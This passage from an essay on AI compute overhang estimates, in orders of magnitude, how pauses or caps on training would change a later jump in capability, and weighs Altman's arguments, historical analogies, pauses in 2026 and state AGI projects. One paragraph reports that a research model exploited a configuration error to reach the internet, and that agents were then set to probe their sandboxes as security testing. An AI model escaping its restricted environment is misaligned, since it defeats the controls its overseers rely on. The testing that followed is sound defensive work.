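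But it would leave them well short of the 4.7 OOMs they would have gained in four ordinary years at that pace, because training compute has grown mostly through higher spending. To catch up completely, the new project would also have to spend about 160 times as much as the last one before the pause.

The jump is much smaller if the rule only limits the size of training runs, because developers can then train a new model under the limit every year with the latest algorithms. They gain the 1.9 OOMs from algorithms gradually, and only the 0.6 OOMs from hardware remain to be gained when the limit ends.

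A pause could also slow improvements in hardware and algorithms, because chip makers would lose orders and researchers would lose the large experiments that show which ideas work. If computation got only 1.2 times cheaper each year and algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient, four years of progress would add about 1 OOM. The table compares the cases in OOMs of effective compute, with spending held constant in every row but the first.

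| Four years of | Gained along the way | Jump at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| No new frontier models; chips and research continue | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A fixed limit on run size; chips and research continue | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| No new frontier models; chips and research slow down | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A fixed limit on run size; chips and research slow down | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

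A richer project could make a larger jump. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year because people wanted to run existing models, it would be 46 times as large after four years. A government that took over those chips would gain 1.7 OOMs from hardware instead of 0.6.

A project that has to build its own data centres can't move so quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute lengthens lead times by about a year. On the trend alone, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would push that to about 2035. A lab with enough machines can still enlarge a single run faster than this by giving it a greater share of them. According to an estimate in Transformer, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. A sudden jump of 2 OOMs from there would take about 20 million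 of the same chips, and they would have to exist already.

The improvements also help small projects. After four years at the faster rates, a model that once cost $1 billion to train would cost about $3 million. A government that wanted to stop anyone from building such models would have to watch far more organisations than at the start.

### Altman's case for short timelines

In OpenAI's 2023 roadmap, Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. He expected short timelines to make coordination easier and to slow the takeoff by reducing the compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment and society more time to adapt.

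He didn't spell out the link between timelines and overhang, but he probably reasoned that AGI's owners can run more copies and train larger successors if the world has more chips when it arrives. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world would have 46 times as many chips if AGI arrived four years later. If algorithms have improved too, each copy may need less hardware. The owners of an early AGI could therefore run fewer copies.

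A reader of the roadmap pointed out that AGI could take ten years in two different ways. Researchers might work on it throughout and use better chips as they become available, which would leave little unused compute at the end. Or they might stop for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately, with hardware that nobody had yet used for it. Altman's argument applies much better to the ten-year stop, and it gives little reason to hurry if the alternative is ten years of steady work.

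If "overhang" means headroom, as it did for the commenter who found Altman's remark baffling, short timelines can make it larger. Suppose AGI had needed 3 OOMs more compute than GPT-3 and someone had built it soon after 2020. Developers could have reached 4 to 5 OOMs above GPT-3 within a few years, so the AGI's owners could have followed it with a model trained on 10 to 100 times as much compute. The world had far fewer chips then, which supports Altman, but the largest training run also used a tiny share of them. Fewer chips would have limited the number of copies on the first day, but would not have prevented rapid growth over the next two years.

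Critics also thought Altman's business plans contradicted the argument, because if a shortage of chips keeps the takeoff slow, more chip factories should make it faster. In 2024 he was trying to raise money to expand chip production, with $7 trillion the figure most often mentioned, and in 2025 OpenAI made compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

Some people defended the plan by arguing that new chips would go straight into use. Developers would then learn from each larger system before building the next, whereas idle chips would pile up until someone used them all at once. One commenter who worked on AI hardware added that chips designed for today's networks might be of little use for a very different kind of AI. But factories can switch to making whatever chips sell, and extra supply also lowers the price of general-purpose chips. Chips now used to answer customers' questions could also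 run copies of an AGI later. Using chips reduces the headroom for training only if they are used for the largest training runs.

Altman could have had other good reasons to want more chips. The fear of an overhang isn't one of them.

### Whether developers would catch up after a pause

A pause may be worth having even if it leads to faster progress later. Suppose that stopping for a year now shortens the last stage before TAI by six months. The pause gains six months overall, but safety researchers may get much more done per month in the last stage, when they can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If a month in that stage is worth two months now, the pause breaks even, and if it is worth three, the pause does harm. The argument against pausing depends on both a large speedup later and late months being worth much more than current ones.

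In its 2023 analysis of limits on training compute, AI Impacts disputes the assumption that a rebound would follow automatically. It argues that rapid progress follows only if the limit suddenly disappears or developers evade it, and only if they can then largely catch up. A limit that stays in force and nobody can evade produces no jump, however much unused compute exists. A government can also raise the limit gradually.

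AI Impacts compares two simple models of whether developers catch up after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything that follows by two years. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two but doesn't say where.

It gives several reasons to doubt that a later project would catch up completely. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A lab that stops training new models also loses some of the revenue, investors, researchers and data they bring in, and some of the speed-up they can give to research. Multiplying the yearly rates, as in the table, assumes that a project loses nothing by skipping four years of practice.

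*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes the premise that everything except the paused runs would continue as before. A pause would reduce demand for chips, for research on better chips and algorithms, and for the tools and staff that large runs require. Many of these improvements depend on earlier ones, so spending a lot of money after the pause wouldn't produce them all at once. The essay also questions how fast developers could use up an overhang. If the last stage before superintelligence would have taken about two years without a pause, safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

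A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. If each year's new chips were four times as good as the previous year's, hardware would improve 64-fold. The commenter assumed an equal gain from algorithms, for a combined improvement of 4,096-fold. The commenter also assumed that willingness to spend would double each year, which brings the total to about 32,000-fold, or 4.5 OOMs.

These rates are too high. The fourfold figure came from comparing how fast two generations of a gaming card could run models, and the commenter assumed a new generation every year. If each year computation gets 1.4 times cheaper, algorithms get three times better and spending doubles, the total gain over three years is about 590-fold, or 2.8 OOMs. Developers who never paused would gain about 3,400-fold in three years at the recent pace, so the commenter's figure implies a jump almost ten times larger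 than normal progress would have produced.

Another commenter objected, more convincingly, that governments would probably restrict only the largest training runs. Companies would keep improving algorithms and buying chips to run their existing models, and the commenter guessed that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. This is plausible for the hardware, but developers under such a limit can use the better algorithms immediately, which makes the eventual jump smaller.

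A later objection is to the premise that the stock of chips grows independently of AI progress. Demand from AI companies has increased chip production enormously since 2020, and some of them are paying to restart nuclear power plants for their data centres. Video games and ordinary computing would never have drawn this much investment. If AI progress drives chip production, slowing AI also slows growth in the stock of chips available to a later project.

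This argument is strongest against the claim that people should build AGI quickly to avoid an overhang, since hurrying increases chip production. It is weaker as a defence of short or narrow pauses, because chip makers already have factories under construction and orders to fill. One commenter expected cuts in hardware research to take a few years to begin. A one-year limit on the largest training runs might hardly reduce chip production, though a five-year ban that people expected to last could reduce it a lot.

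Governments could also restrict the chips directly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain AI development considerable leverage. A pause that included chip production would remove most of the hardware part of the jump.

### How other technologies recovered

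For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a similar rebound, where a steady trend stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then caught up because some important input had kept improving. He found no good example.

The land speed record came closest to such a jump. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers put them in cars, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to the old trend. Record-breaking cars account for practically none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in racing couldn't slow the engines' development. AI companies, by contrast, are among the main customers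 for the chips they use, so a halt in AI development could slow progress in chips.

Optical cables show a more convincing return to trend, but no ban preceded it. Engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the next generation, and progress jumped once they did. That jump is more like the result of a sudden insight than a rebound after a pause.

Governments also seldom lift a restriction completely. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed the following year they had to follow strict guidelines. Nobody expects nuclear power to catch up with the falling cost trend of the 1960s if regulation is loosened. Its supporters hope that looser regulation could cut construction costs by a factor of 10, but catching up with that trend would require a cut by a factor of about a million.

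This is decent evidence against treating a full catch-up as the default. It isn't strong evidence about a limit on training compute, because few technologies have an input that developers can multiply by 100 just by diverting existing machines. The historical cases also provide little evidence about a pause of a few months, which is too short for investors and researchers to leave the field.

### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

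AI companies tried some short pauses in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September.

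OpenAI paused later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. At the recent pace, effective compute grows by less than 10% in 11 days.

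Anthropic chose a longer delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. It would wait longer if its safety work wasn't far enough along. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

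So the delay stopped one very large run and slowed algorithmic research somewhat, but chip production continued and Anthropic's ability to buy chips was growing. The company had raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. At the New Carlisle data centre's cost per H100 equivalent, that would pay for about 1.6 million, more than twice as many as the site has.

This fits the second row of the table better than the fourth, though on a scale of weeks instead of years. Six weeks at the normal pace add about 0.14 OOMs, or 37%, to effective compute. Even if Anthropic caught up completely in January, outsiders probably couldn't tell, since estimates of a single model's training compute can be wrong by far more than that. The pauses show which inputs companies are willing to stop, but they aren't enough to resolve the disagreement about catching up.

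They do meet one of AI Impacts' conditions for a rebound, because a voluntary pause can end at any time. A lasting pause would probably need a law. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制*, a fuller Chinese version of the same article, competitors who agreed to slow down might break cartel rules, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Amodei's proposals for such a law would affect different inputs. Congress could limit the compute that companies use to improve their models or, as he prefers, forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of ability without suitable safeguards. He also suggests that companies should not use a much stronger new model to help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. This would directly slow algorithmic progress, at least to the extent that AI does the research.

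The size of the eventual jump depends on whether the limit applies to compute or to ability. Models can keep improving under a fixed limit on compute as algorithms improve, but a fixed limit on ability stops anyone from using better algorithms to build a stronger model. Unused algorithmic progress then accumulates along with cheaper hardware. If Congress abolished that limit after four years, the jump could be closer to 2.5 orders of magnitude than to 0.6. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed a limit on ability that rises in steps, with each step open only to companies that have shown they can handle its risks. If the steps were small, this would release the accumulated progress gradually.

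Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with both companies about the need to slow down. UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. We would expect this if AI progress drives chip production, but no one has reported that pauses this short reduced orders.

### A state-led project in each case

The three cases lead to different conclusions about a state that starts late. In late 2026, one leading company could use about 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than the largest known run, and a maximal project could use about 3 orders of magnitude more.

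If TAI needs less than 1.8 OOMs more compute, the state would be too late to build it first, because a company could probably finish the training run before a legislature voted on the money. The state could still take over the company or its model, which might greatly affect who controls TAI, but the state's additional compute wouldn't have made TAI possible.

If TAI needs between 1.8 and 3 OOMs more compute, the project is decisive as long as it starts before ordinary progress closes the gap. A pause on the largest commercial runs would give the state more time, so it could make a brief advantage last.

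If TAI needs more than 3 OOMs, the project fails unless algorithms or hardware improve first, so starting later can help. Suppose the requirement is 4.5 OOMs. A project that starts today falls short by a factor of about 30. After four years without new frontier models, but with continued progress in chips and research, the improvements are worth 2.5 OOMs. One company could then manage the equivalent of 4.3 OOMs, which is slightly too little, while a maximal state project could manage 5.5 and succeed. If the pause has also slowed chips and research, the improvements are worth only 1 OOM, and even the maximal project falls short by a factor of 3.

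In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing, so it needn't own them outright.

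His main reason is that officials will treat superintelligence as a weapon once they see it coming, and that no private company can protect it from foreign spies. He compares the change in attitude he expects to the early weeks of Covid-19, when Congress went from paying little attention to spending more than 10% of GDP. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

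One critic accepted most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecast but denied that such a project was inevitable. Modern armies need electricity, steel, jet engines and computers, yet governments mostly buy them from private industry and keep only the last steps of weapons production secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception. If AGI turns out to be a general input that each user combines with their own tools and information, a government could protect its military uses without taking over the whole industry.

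The critic is right that military importance alone doesn't lead to nationalisation. But a commenter replied that AGI, unlike electricity, requires a training run on an enormous cluster, which is very hard to copy, and produces a file that a spy can steal. That makes AGI somewhat more like a bomb, and gives a government a reason to step in and a place to do it. So far, the American debate has moved towards regulation, though Aschenbrenner's prediction runs until 2028. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed auditors to test models, and a regulator that can block them. Neither he nor Altman has proposed that the state build the models itself.

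A project could also come too late to matter. In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, more than two years passed after Einstein's 1939 letter to the president before a full-scale effort began in December 1941. At 1 OOM a year, AI companies would gain more than 2 OOMs in that time, enough to move a requirement from one end of the middle case to the other.

Governments would have a better chance if a weaker system alarmed them early. A commenter on the nationalisation debate imagined AI that can do many routine jobs but not research, trained for about $100 billion just as spending reached its limit. If AI that can do research needed another 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more compute, governments might have years to gain control of the necessary chips. The commenter thought it equally possible that the first system able to do those routine jobs could also do research, in which case governments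 would notice only after companies had built it.
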